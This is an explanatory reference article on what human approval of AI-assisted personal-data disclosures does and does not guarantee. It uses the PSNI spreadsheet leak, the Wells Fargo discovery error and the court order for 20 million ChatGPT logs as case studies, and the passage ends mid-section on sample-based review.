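# Human sign-off on AI-assisted disclosures of personal data: what separation of duties does and does not guarantee

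## What a sign-off on a disclosure consists of

A disclosure is a release of records containing personal data to someone outside the group that holds them. The recipient may be a person who wants to see her own file, the other side in a lawsuit, a researcher, or the public. Before the release, someone has to find the records, decide which ones the recipient should get, and remove details the recipient has no right to see. A disclosure is AI-assisted when software proposes which records to release or which details to remove, and a person approves. This approval is the sign-off, and it can mean quite different things depending on what the person could see when giving it.

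### One request from search to sending

In an invented case, Janet Pryce, who worked in the lettings office of an English housing charity until March 2025, emails the charity in January 2026 to ask for all the emails about her. UK law gives her a right to a copy of her personal information, and asking for it is called a subject access request. *A guide to subject access*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out the rules. The charity must make a reasonable and proportionate search and reply within one month, which it may extend by up to two more if the request is complex. A records officer will prepare the reply, and the charity's data protection manager will approve it.

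The officer starts by choosing mailboxes, dates and search terms. Software may propose further terms, such as a nickname that colleagues used for Pryce, or rank emails by how likely they are to concern her. At this point the manager can only approve a plan. ICO's *How do we find and retrieve the relevant information?* (December 2025 version) limits which plans he can approve, because it requires a search to cover the "Deleted items" folder, archives and backups. If the charity has good reason to think that staff hold information about Pryce on their own phones, it should ask them to look. Suppose the search returns 3,100 emails.

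Pryce was only copied into most of these emails. The ICO gives a very similar example, in which an employer finds 2,000 emails that an employee was copied into but whose content doesn't relate to her. The employer doesn't have to hand over all 2,000. It can tell her that her name and email address appear on them and give her those two items, or it can send her one of the emails as a sample with the other details redacted. But it must give her a copy of any email whose content does relate to her. So someone has to sort the 3,100, and a classifier (software that assigns items to categories) may flag 240 of them as being about Pryce. The manager can approve the 240 by reading them, but to approve setting aside the other 2,860, he would have to read some of those too.

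The next step is redaction, which means removing or blacking out parts of a record before release. The 240 emails mention tenants, other staff and one colleague's illness. Software may propose a black box for each name, phone number and health detail, and the officer accepts the proposals, rejects them or adds more. The ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when redacting information?* (2025) advises organisations to redact only a copy and to record who redacted the information, when and why. It also suggests that a peer or senior colleague review the redactions, or a sample of them. At this step, the manager can approve each decision separately, with the reason beside it.

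The officer then converts the emails to PDF for Pryce. She made her request electronically, so the charity must give her the data in a commonly used electronic format. From this step on, what the file contains can differ from what appears on screen. ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is ‘hidden’* (2025) lists what a document may hide: comments, tracked changes, embedded files, and metadata, which is information about the document itself, such as its author. Converting to PDF does not reveal all of this. Converting to plain text or a bare table of values shows everything that can be displayed but removes formatting, formulas and images, so it is better for checking the file than for sending it.

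Software can also help with this check. Microsoft's Document Inspector, which looks for hidden content in Office files, finds comments and text formatted as invisible, but it does not find white text on a white background. The ICO's *Disclosing documents to the public securely* (2025), which covers replies to a single requester as well as online publication, tells staff to keep checking documents themselves even after running such a tool. One check it suggests is whether the file is larger than expected for its contents.

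When the manager gives his final approval, he may be looking at a two-line summary, the PDF on his screen, or a record that identifies one particular file. The officer then attaches the PDF to a message, the mail program suggests an address, and the officer sends the message.

The charity can err by exposing information it should have hidden, such as the colleague's illness, or by withholding information it should have released, such as an email in which two managers discuss how to get rid of Pryce. Wrongful exposure harms someone who may never have heard of the request, while wrongful withholding harms Pryce, who will have trouble noticing it and cannot complain about an email she does not know exists. The manager is also badly placed to notice a missing email. If he reads the finished PDF, he has a fair chance of spotting an exposed name and can question a black box that seems too large,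 but an email dropped at the selection stage is not in the PDF.

### Why there are two people

Separation of duties is a rule that no one person can both prepare and release something. In computer security, the idea goes back to Roger Needham, who pointed out in 1973 that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included this idea, under the name "separation of privilege", in their eight design principles for protecting information in 1975. They reasoned that when different people hold the keys, one accident or one dishonest employee is not enough to open the lock. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

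David Clark and David Wilson brought the commercial version of separation of duties into computer security in 1987. They split a purchase into parts, including ordering the goods, recording their arrival and authorising the payment, and gave each part to a different employee. A clerk who controls only one part needs accomplices to pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrive, which a clerk who controls every part could do alone.

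The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the rule in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards last revised in 2020, with a minor update in August 2025. Control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating and to set up access permissions to match. The control is meant to address the abuse of authorised privileges and reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". A related control, dual authorization, blocks an action until two authorised people have approved it. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating this duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

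The housing charity could meet AC-5 by setting up its system so that the officer's account cannot send the reply until the manager's account releases it. Neither AC-5 nor the dual authorization control specifies what the second person must look at or for how long.

Comparing sign-off to a two-key lock leaves out the need for the second person to judge independently, since a key works even when its holder isn't paying attention. This omission matters little for fraud. An officer who wanted to slip a rival's medical record into the release would have to persuade the manager or hope he wasn't looking, and the risk of being caught is itself a deterrent. But the manager's value against honest mistakes depends on his judging the disclosure independently.

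How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers miss the same names. Suppose the officer and the manager would each, working alone, overlook one in ten of the names that should be redacted. The share of names that gets past both is the officer's miss rate multiplied by the manager's miss rate *on the names the officer missed*. If their mistakes are independent, that is 0.1 × 0.1, or one name in a hundred. If the manager inspects only the places where the officer has already put a box, he misses everything the officer missed, so the share is 0.1 × 1, or one name in ten, the same as without his review. Real pairs of reviewers presumably fall somewhere between these two figures, and only experiments can show where.

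Independence is harder to secure when software does the first review. The officer works from the program's highlights and the manager works from the officer's version of them, so both signatures may depend on one program's search. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or miss what it missed instead of checking independently, can lead to either kind of error. A reviewer may leave a name exposed because the software did not highlight it, or leave a harmless passage blacked out because the software highlighted it.

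### Three things an approval can cover

Independence concerns how the second person judges. Approvals also differ in what that person judges, and can be divided into three kinds on that basis. The names for these kinds are this reference's own and do not come from law or any standard.

- *Scope approval* is approval of a description of the release: whose data, which fields, which dates, which recipient.
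- *View approval* is approval of what a screen or printout shows of the release.
- *Exact-file approval* is approval tied to the precise bytes that will leave, so that any later change cancels it.

The charity's manager can give any of these correctly and Pryce can still receive the wrong thing.

A manager can approve the scope of a disclosure without seeing the file. The officer writes to the manager proposing to send "emails about Janet Pryce, January 2024 to March 2025, other people's details removed, to her home email address". The manager rightly agrees, because she is entitled to those emails. But the search matched on her surname, and 14 of the 240 emails in the file are about a tenant called Colin Pryce and his rent arrears. The manager could not have known this from the description, and the file may not have existed when he agreed. Scope approval is still useful in a way the other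 two kinds of sign-off are not, because it settles whether a release of this kind should happen and who should receive it, which cannot be determined by inspecting the file.

Suppose instead that the manager opens the PDF and reads all 410 pages. He finds Colin Pryce and has him taken out. Every remaining page looks right, with a black box over each name that should have one. But the officer drew the boxes on top of the text, which is still underneath. The ICO warns that a recipient may be able to recover it by copying the page and pasting it into Notepad, a plain text editor. The manager approved what he saw on screen, but the file still contains the names. Spreadsheets can hide data in even more ways. In 2023, the Northern Ireland police released a spreadsheet with hidden data behind a table that staff had checked.

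View approval also doesn't cover changes made after the manager approves the file. Say the officer used proper redaction software and the manager approves the PDF on Tuesday. On Wednesday the officer notices a wrong date on the cover sheet and exports the emails again, but accidentally from the folder of unredacted versions. The new PDF has the same file name and number of pages. Clear labels on the redacted and unredacted copies, which the ICO recommends, make this mistake less likely, but the manager's approval does not prevent it.

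Exact-file approval closes that gap. It usually relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which in practice changes whenever the file does. The system stores the hash when the manager approves, computes it again when the officer presses send, and blocks the message if the two differ. The nearest official counterpart is a pair of provisions under control AU-10 in the NIST catalogue. The first keeps the reviewer's identity attached to the information under review. The second has the system verify that link at release, for instance with a cryptographic checksum such as a hash, to prevent unauthorised changes between review and release. Wednesday's export would fail this check. The same provisions allow the reviewer to be an automated function separate from the release, so a valid link does not by itself prove that a human read anything.

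A matching hash also does not make the contents right. The manager reads the PDF, confirms that no text survives under the boxes, and approves it, and the officer sends that exact file. On page 167, someone still refers to the sick colleague by a nickname that the software did not highlight and that neither the officer nor the manager recognised. The email about getting rid of Pryce is missing because its writers called her "JP" and the classifier scored it as irrelevant. The hash still matches because nobody has altered the file, and it would also match if the manager had approved the PDF without opening it.

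The fingerprint covers the file but not the address. If the mail program completes "Janet" to a different Janet and the officer does not notice, the approved file goes to the wrong person, unless the system also ties the approval to the recipient. The charity can do little about it afterwards. In its control on releases, NIST observes that organisations can directly protect information only while it is inside their own systems, so it calls for validation before anything leaves.

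## The Northern Ireland police spreadsheet: a checked table inside an unchecked file

On 8 August 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) answered a question about how many people it employed at each rank. The spreadsheet it published gave the totals, but it also listed the name, rank and workplace of all 9,483 officers and staff. The case involved no AI. PSNI staff made the file in Excel, and people did every check. Several people approved the release, and two official investigations recorded what these approvers looked at. *Protecting From Within* (O'Doherty and Vickers-Pearson, 2023) reconstructed the release for PSNI and the board that oversees it, and the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2024) gives the regulator's account.

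### From request to publication

The request arrived on 3 August through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes freedom of information requests and the replies. The requester wanted the number of officers at each rank and of civilian staff at each grade. Six minutes later, the same person asked how many were substantive (permanently in the post), temporary or acting. PSNI treated the two messages as one request, which it could have answered in full with totals and no names.

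PSNI's Corporate Information Branch, which handles these requests, passed the question to human resources (HR). An HR employee started with an Excel file downloaded from the HR database. Its single worksheet, titled "SAP DOWNLOAD" after the database, listed everyone in post, suspended or on a career break. According to the ICO, the worksheet's 32 columns, one of them unused, included surname, initials, rank or grade, job role, department, work location, gender and service number, but no home addresses. The employee built a pivot table, which groups and counts rows, and then added a worksheet for the reply.

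On 7 August, a colleague prepared the file for release. O’Doherty and Vickers-Pearson report that this colleague checked the formatting, confirmed that the table answered the question, and looked for formulas and high-risk information. The remaining job was to delete the other worksheets. Excel shows worksheets as tabs along the bottom of the window, and when the tabs don't all fit, three dots appear at the end of the row. As the colleague moved along the row, the SAP DOWNLOAD tab slid out of view on the left. The colleague then left for five to ten minutes to deal with something else. On returning, the colleague deleted every tab on screen except the reply, having forgotten the one on the left and not knowing what the dots meant. (The ICO's account has one employee doing both the counting and the deleting.)

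The next morning, the Head of Workforce Planning opened the file, checked the table and approved it, and HR sent the file to the Corporate Information Branch at 10:09. A decision-maker there, the official who prepares the reply, copied and renamed the file and tried to paste the table into the reply letter, but the letter template's formatting prevented this. If the paste had worked, PSNI could have sent the table without the spreadsheet. The decision-maker then tidied the fonts and colours and sent a copy to the communications department, which replied that there were no issues. At 14:31, the decision-maker uploaded the letter and the spreadsheet to the website.

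Police officers raised the alarm at about 16:10. PSNI asked the website to remove the file at 16:47, and the website hid it four minutes later. The names had been public for about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

### What each person approved

The table below sorts the checks by what was approved: a description, what a screen shows, or the exact file. The facts come from O'Doherty and Vickers-Pearson and from the ICO, who do not use these categories.

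| Who checked | What they checked | Kind of approval |
|---|---|---|
| HR employee preparing the release | The table's format and content | View approval of one worksheet |
| Head of Workforce Planning | Whether the table was accurate and relevant | View approval of one worksheet |
| Corporate Information Branch, on receipt | Whether the reply was complete and HR had reported any likely harm | Closest to scope approval |
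| Decision-maker in the same branch | The form on which HR reports likely harm, then the table while restyling it | Closest to scope approval, then view approval of one worksheet |
| Communications department | The restyled copy | View approval of one worksheet |

Nobody gave exact-file approval, but it would not have helped on its own, because the file the Head of Workforce Planning approved already contained the names.

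Four people looked at the table. If each of them independently overlooked one wrong total in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But their chances of missing the SAP DOWNLOAD worksheet were not independent. Anyone who looks only at the table and does not know what the three dots mean will miss the other worksheet every time. A fifth approver of this kind would have made a wrong total less likely to get through, but would not have reduced the chance of releasing the names. One person who knew how to look for other worksheets could have stopped the release.

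PSNI had not decided who should do that. O’Doherty and Vickers-Pearson found that staff described a series of "sign off" opportunities but nobody had clearly defined what each was for. HR's contact for these requests mainly passed messages along, whereas the equivalent in most other forces is a trained gatekeeper whose documented duties can include checking for hidden data. HR managers were unsure whether to send the Corporate Information Branch only the answer or everything used to produce it.

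The process also had a good record. The reviewers examined two years of published replies, covering thousands of disclosures, and found it largely free of data breaches. This does not prove that the checks worked, because an approval step that cannot detect hidden worksheets will look reliable as long as nobody leaves one in a file.

### Why following the procedure was not enough

Article 32 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the country's main data protection law, requires an organisation to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep personal data secure. Which measures are appropriate depends on the available technology, the cost, how the organisation uses the data, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The organisation must assess the risks, including the risk of unauthorised disclosure. Article 5(1)(f) makes the same duty a basic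 principle.

The ICO noted that a leak does not by itself prove that an organisation has broken Article 32, so it examined PSNI's measures, which PSNI had to show were adequate. It found that PSNI had been in breach from 25 May 2018, when the duty took effect, until 14 June 2024. The breach began more than five years before the names got out and concerned the way staff analysed the workforce file to answer freedom of information requests, including requests that led to no leak.

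PSNI told the ICO that its staff had followed the existing process, and it took no disciplinary action. The ICO agreed, which made the breach evidence that the process was inadequate. PSNI's written instruction mentioned checks and quality assurance without explaining what they should involve. The decision-maker's checklist included a question about whether the requester's contact details were correct, but none about hidden data. The decision-maker could ask a team leader to review a reply using a checklist that covered legal exemptions and spelling, but this was optional, and in this case the decision-maker did not discuss the reply with a manager. PSNI had no guidance on using Excel. The HR and Corporate Information Branch staff involved had completed their mandatory training, but it did not cover the risk of hidden data in attachments.

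In June 2023, about seven weeks before the release, a national police advice unit emailed all forces a warning about hidden data in Excel files, including that a file can have more worksheets than visible tabs. PSNI forwarded the email to its freedom of information staff without further instructions and did not ask them to confirm that they had read it. The ICO had also fined three other public bodies between 2013 and 2018 over spreadsheets they had shared, and had published guidance on hidden data. The ICO concluded that PSNI had been negligent. PSNI also could not produce any assessment of how much security this work needed, which was a separate breach of Article 32.

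The ICO described a set of measures that would have satisfied it, though it accepted that others might also have worked. PSNI could have sent spreadsheets only to requesters who asked for that format. The decision-maker could have checked every electronic file for hidden data, and a team leader could have repeated the check whenever the reply included a spreadsheet. The written checklists would have included both checks, and staff would have been trained to do them. So the ICO saw value in a second person, provided that both people knew what to look for.

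PSNI's first fix did not meet the standard. The day after the release, it told staff to send all freedom of information replies as PDFs, and in September 2023 it also allowed CSV, a plain text format for tables. The ICO acknowledged that this improved security but found that PSNI had not added the rule to its main instruction or the decision-maker's checklist. It also found that the rule conflicted with a requester's legal right to receive information in their preferred format, such as Excel, where reasonably practicable.

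The legal maximum fine was £17.5 million. The ICO set the seriousness at 80%, citing the harm to officers, the length of the breach and PSNI's negligence. It did not go higher because the breach was unintentional, the data use was not extensive, and PSNI was carrying out a legal duty. It then applied a factor of 40% for PSNI's size, judged by its spending on administrative and industrial staff, which gave £5.6 million (£17.5 million × 0.8 × 0.4). It reduced this to £750,000 under a policy of limiting fines on public bodies. PSNI pleaded financial hardship, but the ICO was not persuaded that the fine would threaten PSNI's viability.

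The ICO announced the fine in *What price privacy* (2024) and said that simple procedures could have prevented the breach. Its provisional findings five months earlier had been more specific about approval, calling PSNI's "internal procedures and sign-off protocols" inadequate, according to Dissent (2024) in *Police Service of Northern Ireland facing £750k fine following data breach* on DataBreaches.Net.

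### What happened to the officers

A list of names and workplaces is unusually dangerous in Northern Ireland because dissident republicans (armed groups that reject the 1998 peace agreement) target the police. Gunmen had shot a senior detective in February 2023. Many officers hide their job from friends and even relatives. A surname can suggest a Catholic background, and the ICO considered the dissident republican threat particularly acute for Catholic officers. Some entries also suggested covert work, for example by placing a person in an intelligence branch unit marked "secret".

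Two days after the release, dissident republicans claimed to have the data. By 14 August, PSNI was confident that they did. It set up a group to assess threats to individual officers and staff. By 18 October, the group had received 4,024 referrals, more than 800 of them duplicates. In complaints to the ICO, one person described getting up at night to check on noises outside and spending over £1,000 on cameras and lighting, and another described taking a lower-paid job outside the police. When the ICO issued the fine in September 2024, it had seen no evidence that dissident republicans had physically injured anyone as a result of the release.

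The cost has far exceeded early expectations. O'Doherty and Vickers-Pearson cite a senior officer's 2023 estimate to a parliamentary committee of £24 million to £37 million, covering home security, legal claims and a possible fine. In December 2025, Northern Ireland's government agreed to set aside £119 million for compensation alone, almost 160 times the fine. In February 2026, PSNI offered each affected person £7,500 (The Irish Times, *PSNI officers and staff affected by data breach offered £7,500 compensation each*, 2026). If all 9,483 accepted, the payments would total about £71 million. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, welcomed the offer but expected some people in sensitive roles or with easily identifiable names to continue their own claims.

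That same week, some officers who were suing PSNI over the breach found their names on the Northern Ireland courts' public website. The Independent's *First Minister concerned after police officer names appear on NI courts website* (2026) quotes a former senior officer, now a politician, who understood that the list named 41 officers and said it was circulating on WhatsApp. Courts routinely publish such lists unless someone applies for anonymity. The Department of Justice took the online lists down overnight.

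### A similar mistake with Afghan applicants

In February 2022, an official at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet outside authorised government systems. It held data about Afghans who had applied for help, including relocation to Britain, because of their work with UK forces. The Defence Secretary, John Healey, told the House of Commons on 15 July 2025 that the official had believed the file contained the names of 150 applicants. It contained personal information associated with 18,714. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, when part of the data appeared on Facebook, and a court order kept the matter secret until the day of Healey's statement.

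This case did not involve AI either. Like the PSNI staff, the official was wrong about what was in the file. If a manager had been asked to approve sending details of 150 applicants to that recipient, the request would have described a file about 125 times smaller than the real one. The manager could have carefully approved the scope without finding the mistake. Comparing the number of people in the file with the number in the description would have exposed it.

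### Checks that address hidden content

Exporting to a plain format removes many of the places where data can be hidden. When a user saves an Excel file as CSV, Excel warns that it will save only the current worksheet. In PSNI's case, the warning might have alerted someone to the other worksheet, and even if everyone had ignored it, the exported file would not have contained the names. Export also removes the copy of the source data that a pivot table can keep. The ICO notes that a reader can bring up this data by double-clicking the table, so deleting the original worksheet is not always enough.

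But exporting the wrong worksheet would publish the names in plain text. Exporting to a plain format also doesn't remove personal details from the cells that staff meant to release. Some requesters need a working spreadsheet and have a legal right to ask for one, so an organisation cannot rely on plain formats alone.

Automatic inspection can search places a person might not think to open, but the tool has to check for the right thing. The ICO's guidance had recommended Microsoft's Document Inspector, but a footnote to the ICO's penalty notice points out that the tool does not alert users to worksheets whose tabs are merely out of view. The SAP DOWNLOAD worksheet's tab was too far to the left to be seen, but the worksheet was not set to "hidden", so a clean result from Document Inspector would have been falsely reassuring. A simple program that listed every worksheet and counted its rows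 would have reported one with thousands of rows in a file that was supposed to contain a short table.

Some organisations also use data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing material and blocks anything that looks sensitive. O'Doherty and Vickers-Pearson found that PSNI had a basic version that relied on security labels. The file had no label, because the HR database did not add one to downloads and nobody had added one by hand. They recommended software that also examines the content. This would probably have caught a list of 9,483 names, but it could still miss a nickname or unusual job title that identifies one person. It would also have to cover every route out of the organisation, since an email filter would not stop a file uploaded to a website.

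**Opening the outgoing file afresh** means that someone who did not prepare the file opens the copy about to be sent and looks for everything in it. The Head of Workforce Planning opened the spreadsheet, but only to check the table. In a useful check, the reviewer would scroll through all the tabs, then look for hidden rows and columns, and compare the file's size with the size expected for its intended contents. Comparing sizes would help reveal a forgotten staff list, but not a one-line comment naming an informant, which adds almost nothing to the file's size. The reviewer can find only what the program displays and what they have learned to look for.

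This check has to come last because PSNI's decision-maker copied and edited the spreadsheet after HR had approved it. Recording a hash of the inspected file with the approval would reveal such a change.

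## Court discovery: a bank's client data and twenty million chat logs

Opening the outgoing file afresh is practical when it is one spreadsheet, but in a lawsuit a lawyer may have to sign for thousands or millions of documents. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must give the other, or "produce", documents that bear on the dispute, including ones that damage its own case. A party can also use a subpoena, a legally binding demand, to get documents from a person or company outside the lawsuit. Many of these documents include details about people who have no part in the dispute and have never heard of it.

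### How lawyers select documents and what they sign

Lawyers have long used keyword searches to find relevant documents, but these searches can miss more than the searchers realise. In a 1985 experiment, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and their assistants search about 40,000 documents from a real lawsuit. The searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%.

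With ranking software, a lawyer instead labels some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from the labels and ranks the rest. The lawyer then labels the top-ranked documents, which gives the classifier more examples, and repeats this until hardly any new relevant documents turn up. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved this kind of review in 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Lawyers can now also have a large language model label each document, following written instructions that describe what is relevant.

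These tools mostly select documents for relevance. An email about a disputed loan may be what the other side asked for and still contain the borrower's Social Security number. Someone has to check the selected documents again for confidential details and for privileged material, such as a client's request for legal advice.

Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every response to a discovery request. The signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "a reasonable inquiry", the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonably burdensome. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must impose a sanction.

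The committee that drafted the rule explained in 1983 that the test is objective, meaning the lawyer's investigation and conclusions must be reasonable in the circumstances. She may rely on what the client and other lawyers report, where appropriate, and the rule does not require her to read every document. The committee also explained that by signing a response, the lawyer certifies that she has made a reasonable effort to make sure the client has handed over everything the request covers. So the signature mainly guards against wrongful withholding. Protecting strangers whose details are in the documents depends more on other tools, above all the protective order, a court order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

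### Wells Fargo: a review that stopped at a thousand documents

In July 2017, a lawyer for the US bank Wells Fargo sent an encrypted CD to a lawyer for one of its former employees. The CD held details of about 50,000 of the bank's customers. Accounts of the case describe keyword searches and review software but no AI, but the bank's lawyer approved documents that software had picked out and displayed for her.

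The former employee, Gary Sinderbrand, was suing his brother, who still worked for Wells Fargo, for defamation in New Jersey. The bank was not a party, but Sinderbrand's lawyer subpoenaed it for emails. According to *Monkey See… Now, How NOT To Do* (2017), by the law firm Mintz, the bank agreed to search four employees' mailboxes. An outside vendor that handles electronic documents for lawsuits ran the search and found about 2,500 emails. Angela Turiano, the bank's outside lawyer, then reviewed the results in the vendor's software.

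Turiano explained what went wrong in a sworn statement to a New York court on 24 July. eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Lessons to Be Learned from the Wells Fargo eDiscovery Inadvertent Disclosure*, from a company that sells eDiscovery services, quotes the main paragraph. She had reviewed what she thought were the complete results, marking emails as confidential or privileged, but her view showed only a set number of documents at a time. She had "only reviewed the first thousand documents", and the vendor produced others that she had never opened. She had also flagged documents for the vendor to redact, and nobody redacted them. She accepted that she might have marked some documents wrongly.

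Her account doesn't explain why the vendor released emails she had never opened. She said she had told it to produce the emails she had marked, except those tagged for withholding, and an unopened email should have had no mark. Perhaps the vendor released every email without a withholding tag, which would include any that a reviewer overlooked. If it had released only documents tagged "reviewed", it would have held back the ones she overlooked.

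Turiano was certain of her review until she found the mistake. When one of Sinderbrand's lawyers told her on 20 July that the CD contained customer data, she replied that she had personally reviewed the thousands of emails from the vendor. The next day, she told the New York judge that she had reviewed "each and every email". Both statements appear in Mill Lane Management's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Order to Show Cause* (2017), a brief for Sinderbrand and his company, which had an interest in making her look careless. But her own sworn statement three days later contradicts them, as she had reached the end of a list without realising it was cut off.

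The production came to 15,000 pages and 1.4 gigabytes. Mintz traces the customer data to attachments on emails that Turiano had not reviewed. The attachments included large spreadsheets of names, Social Security numbers and investment details. One unreviewed email can therefore expose thousands of people, so the number of unreviewed emails is a poor measure of the harm.

This was view approval, and the view was incomplete. Comparing the number of documents reviewed with the number on the CD would have revealed the gap. A small random check of the CD would have revealed it too. Suppose the CD held 1,000 emails that Turiano had read and 1,500 that she had not. If she had picked ten at random, the chance that she had already read all ten would have been 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 10,000.

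Exact-file approval could have blocked the release of the unopened documents, because none of them would have had an approved hash to match. For documents that needed redaction, Turiano would have had to approve the redacted copies.

Wells Fargo had sent the CD without a protective order or a confidentiality agreement, so it had to ask the courts for help. By 26 July, judges in New York and New Jersey had barred Sinderbrand and his lawyers from reviewing or sharing the data, according to Wursthorn's *Restraining Orders Issued in Wells Fargo Client-Data Release* (2017). The New Jersey judge also ordered them to delete their digital copies and give the CD to the court for safekeeping. On 10 August, the New York judge granted a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting ban. Mintz's *The Wells Fargo PII Epic Fail* (2017) adds that the New Jersey court required Sinderbrand to answer questions under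 oath about what he had done with the data. The injunction was still in place in October, when the New York judge sent Sinderbrand's separate contract dispute with the bank to arbitration, according to Gorta's *Contract Suit In Wells Fargo Data Row Sent To Arbitration* (2017).

In *Lawyers for ex-Wells Fargo broker ordered to hand over client data*, Dilts (2017) reports that a spokeswoman for the bank blamed a human error "involving a spreadsheet" and promised increased review of everything it released in legal matters. But a second lawyer using the same cut-off view would have read the same thousand documents.

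### ChatGPT: an order to produce 20 million conversations

Turiano could have read all 2,500 emails. The copyright litigation against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, involved 20 million conversations. Reading them at one minute each, for 1,800 hours a year, would take one person about 185 years.

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI in a federal court in Manhattan. They wanted records of ChatGPT conversations so that experts could analyse, among other things, how ChatGPT drew on news content and how often it attributed false statements to the news organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI stores old conversations in a compressed form that it cannot search, so the two sides agreed to decompress a sample. The news organisations first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked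 for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. In August 2025, they chose the conversations from a list that showed details such as dates but not their contents.

OpenAI then began to de-identify the sample by removing or replacing details that could identify a person. In its objections to the production order, OpenAI (2025) said it was removing names, contact information and numeric identifiers. The process was not designed to remove private details that do not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances, confidential source code or trading strategies. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT how to tell her business partner that she has cancer, and mentions that they run the only vet's practice on a small island. Even with her name and phone number removed, a reader who knows the island could work out who she is.

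In October, the news organisations demanded the whole sample. OpenAI had expected to search it and hand over only relevant conversations. On 7 November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the existing protective order and the company's "exhaustive" de-identification were inadequate. She also cited a case against Anthropic in which the court had ordered production of a full sample of five million records.

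In a letter to Wang a week later, OpenAI (2025) objected that the news organisations were wrong to call the process anonymisation. It also argued that the Anthropic case was different because Anthropic had offered to hand over its sample unfiltered. OpenAI said it had designed the de-identification for a smaller, relevant set, so it would try to strengthen it if it had to produce everything. It expected this to take two more weeks.

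In later objections, filed on 10 December, OpenAI also cited AOL's 2006 release of search queries from 650,000 users. AOL had removed the names, but two New York Times reporters still identified one woman from her searches. OpenAI accused the Times of inconsistency, because the newspaper had successfully resisted handing over 82,150 of its own logs from a tool built on OpenAI's models. It also relied on a 2010 federal appeals court ruling that a judge should not have ordered the release of thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to the relevant ones.

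The news organisations argued that de-identification and the protective order were enough. Wang agreed, and on 3 December she refused to reconsider her order. She accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), found that they were addressed by reducing the sample from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, de-identifying it and placing it under the protective order. As OpenAI pointed out, a smaller sample does little for a user whose conversation is in it. The protective order restricts what the recipients do with a conversation, but they can still read it.

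The following day, Wang extended the production to the authors. OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn her orders, and he refused on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. He distinguished ChatGPT users, who had chosen to give OpenAI their words, from people whose calls the government had wiretapped, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026). A district judge can overturn this kind of order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that Wang's rulings were neither. His ruling is a limited endorsement of the safeguards, because he did not have to decide whether he would have ordered the same thing.

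Wang had also declined to pause the production while Stein considered the objections. OpenAI told Stein in December that it would have to prepare to make the data available as soon as de-identification was finished, probably within days.

The judges approved the scope of the disclosure, meaning which conversations would go to whom and under what restrictions. Wang supported the word "exhaustive" with a footnote noting that OpenAI had spent two and a half months processing the sample. This shows effort, but her order included no figure for how many names the process had missed.

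### Having software read the logs instead

OpenAI had proposed an alternative that would have made human review possible again. OpenAI would search the 20 million conversations for agreed keywords and for n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that also appear in the plaintiffs' works, then hand over the matches under confidentiality protections. For the remaining conversations, the plaintiffs would get a classifier's label for the type of conversation, but not the text.

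How much this would have released depends on what counts as relevant. During the dispute over sample size, the news organisations' expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations contained the relevant output, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million, which one person could read in a few days. The news organisations later put the relevant share at 14% to 24%, or 2.8 to 4.8 million conversations. Wang found all 20 million relevant, because even conversations unrelated to the news could bear on OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT without infringing copyright. A classifier could not have resolved this disagreement, because someone must first define what it should look for.

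The disputed 14% to 24% is the share of messages labelled "Seeking Information" in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues that OpenAI published. The study is one of the larger examples of language models reading private documents in place of people. The team de-identified about a million messages, had models sort them into categories, and did not allow any researcher to see the contents. OpenAI objected that the category also includes questions such as how to poach an egg, which have no bearing on a newspaper's copyright claim. So even if the models had labelled every message correctly, the labels would not have settled the legal question.

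The court allowed machine labels for some purposes. At a hearing in May 2025, Wang had told the parties to use classifiers and other information without content to investigate a different set of OpenAI's records, and both groups of plaintiffs had already received classifier data about ChatGPT. In January, however, Stein upheld her refusal to make the news organisations rely on OpenAI's search of the sample. These rulings concern when a party must accept documents its opponent selected by machine, not how often a language model picks the right documents or misses a name.

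Under OpenAI's plan, the plaintiffs would also have had to trust that the search worked on conversations they could not see, a drawback OpenAI did not mention in its filings. N-gram matching finds copied sentences but can miss a close paraphrase, and a keyword search finds only conversations that contain one of the agreed words. The plan would have exposed far fewer users, but it would have made any wrongly withheld conversation much harder to notice.

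### How much a clean sample proves

Reviewers can use sample-based review when a release is too large for anyone to read in full. They check a subset of the files and infer the quality of the rest, as second-level reviewers at the US Justice Department did with the Epstein files. A person who signs off on this basis is relying on an estimate of the error rate.

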